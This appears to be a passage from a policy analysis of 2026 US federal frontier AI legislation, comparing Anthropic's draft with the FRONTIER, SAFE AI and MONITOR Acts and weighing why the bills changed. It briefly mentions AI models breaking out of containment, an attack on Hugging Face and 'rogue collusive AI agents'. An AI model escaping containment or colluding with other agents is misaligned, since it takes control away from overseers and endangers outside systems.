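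*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the two texts. Both would have overridden the state frontier laws, but Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's text would have let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock repeated his warning that auditors would compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome. Under the same text, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI thought a law that overrode state rules should at least be able to adapt.

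Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim credited Anthropic with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security, on models that break out of containment and on automated AI research, but he thought the draft could prevent stronger regulation later.

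Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered within days. His statement appears in full, with hostile commentary, on thezvi, the blog of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Cimino said the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and left out some things it wanted. He defended the three disputed terms separately:

- On preemption, he said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit regulation, so a bill that ignored them would not move. He conceded that the wording needed work and promised to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and require companies to be able to shut models down.
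- On blocking, he said the power to halt a model was so large that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be too high to use in an emergency.
- On thresholds, he pointed out that the figures came from California's law, and agreed that it was probably time to look at them again.

Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, since officials had forced Fable 5 off the market four months earlier without a hearing. But a court could review an order quickly after the model was offline, as under FRONTIER. Mowshowitz also argued that waiting was much more dangerous for AI than for the workplace hazards in Cimino's comparison.

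A year after California's legislators picked the thresholds as a compromise, Anthropic could defend them as an established standard. Mowshowitz objected that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met them. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would require developers to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems, which would cover such an attack. But the government still could not have blocked the model on those grounds.

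Mowshowitz also rejected the idea that this was only a first draft. He argued that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that Anthropic was asking for less than Congress had already offered. He thought safety advocates had no reason in October to accept a trade they might have taken in June, because the incidents had strengthened their case and Democrats were about to win the House.

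Anthropic's public position then changed substantially. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments before training, put evaluators inside companies, let the government block unsafe models and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful model to develop its successor. Some critics still wanted more, and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

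### The bills in December

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep more protective state laws in place. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of what became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. None of the three overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

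| Proposal | State laws on frontier AI | Who checks the models | How government can stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Blocked for three years | Licensed private verifiers | No emergency power |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Blocked on three subjects, with no end date | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The commerce secretary orders it |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Blocked on similar subjects, along with state orders suspending a model | Self-certified evaluators | Commerce asks a federal court |
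| FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger ones survive | Independent verifiers | Commerce can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger ones survive | Independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Stronger ones survive | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce can block a model that is too dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The government would set standards that models must meet, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay at the current pace of AI progress.

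The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the first condition in the September letter. Every bill meets the coalition's third condition, but only the newer ones meet its first.

### Did refusal win better terms?

If refusal worked, we would expect the sponsors to have changed what the groups objected to before they had any other reason to. The narrowing of the preemption between June and July fits this fairly well. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, partly credited civil society advocates for the better bill when introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

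The dates also make the sponsors' collected objections a more likely cause of the narrower preemption than the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. The official summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) has the same date and already contains the narrower preemption, and the printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bears a stamp from the next morning. Hugging Face had reported the attack about five days before OpenAI's disclosure, but the sponsors had been collecting objections for seven weeks.

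It is harder to say which kind of refusal mattered. The 130 groups wanted Congress to reject the bill and the state legislators wanted the preemption removed, but neither got that in July. The sponsors instead moved to roughly the position of Bullock and Public Knowledge, who had opposed the draft but said what would satisfy them. The louder opposition may have made those two look easy to please, which would be a positive radical flank effect. Trahan also had to worry about her own party, because the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI had said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Refusal didn't protect everything, since the same revision removed the bill's end date and its whistleblower protections.

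The summer's incidents would explain tougher rules on containment, reporting and emergency shutdown, with support from both parties, but they gave legislators no obvious reason to protect state laws. Some of the evidence fits. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited that week's escape when the FRONTIER Act appeared, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, later sought to add language on containment because of it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, Schiff wrote about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The incidents probably account for much of the strength of the December bills. But the power to suspend models was already in the summary dated 21 July, so it was probably a response to earlier events, such as the Fable 5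 order.

Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing. In a survey from early 2026 that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, already said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Obernolte and Trahan proposed broad preemption anyway. If opinion mattered, it was probably because people came to care more about a view they already held. That should have pushed both parties towards regulation, but it would not have settled whether states or Congress should regulate.

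The elections are the explanation that best fits the November changes. If they were the cause, the bills should have changed soon after 3 November, mainly on the Democratic side, because Democrats no longer had to accept preemption to win Republican support. Trahan published her revision 16 days after the vote. Democrats had won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In June, Axios had predicted that a Democratic House would probably use its own framework rather than Trahan's deal. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling on state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

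It is less clear that voters wanted this particular change. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two subjects, and someone angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on preemption. The election result mattered mostly because it changed who had to compromise.

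Anthropic's retreat in October is the clearest test of the effect of public criticism, because the company promised to rewrite its preemption clause within days of the leak, before the election. It conceded on the wording but offered critics only more discussion of blocking. The much stronger outline of 30 November is weaker evidence of that effect because it came after the election.

So refusal probably narrowed the preemption in July, but the election probably did more than refusal did to remove it in November. The September letter may still have mattered, because it gave the new majority a settled list of terms from groups that often disagree. A group that expected this election result also had good reason to wait, because the chance of getting a strong standard without the weak one was rising. Under the earlier formula, that makes the weak standard less attractive.

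Refusal also had a downside. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking, and only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act. No bill has become law, and any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. There is little sign that safety groups stopped a law that was about to pass. In September the July bill was still waiting for its first hearing, and Saxena reported that even Obernolte hoped for one only in November. A supporter of the July compromise could still argue that the groups that refused it gained better drafts but lost the partner who might have helped pass one.

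The new Congress will make the explanations easier to tell apart. If the election was decisive, Republican proposals will probably still include preemption, and Democratic ones will keep the federal floor even if safety groups stop demanding it. If the incidents were decisive, support for the strictest measures should fade during a year with few incidents. If refusal by safety groups is enough by itself, sponsors from either party should improve a weak trade after the groups reject it. Maloy, a Republican, already supports a bill that leaves stronger state laws alone, which would be unexpected if the explanation were purely partisan.
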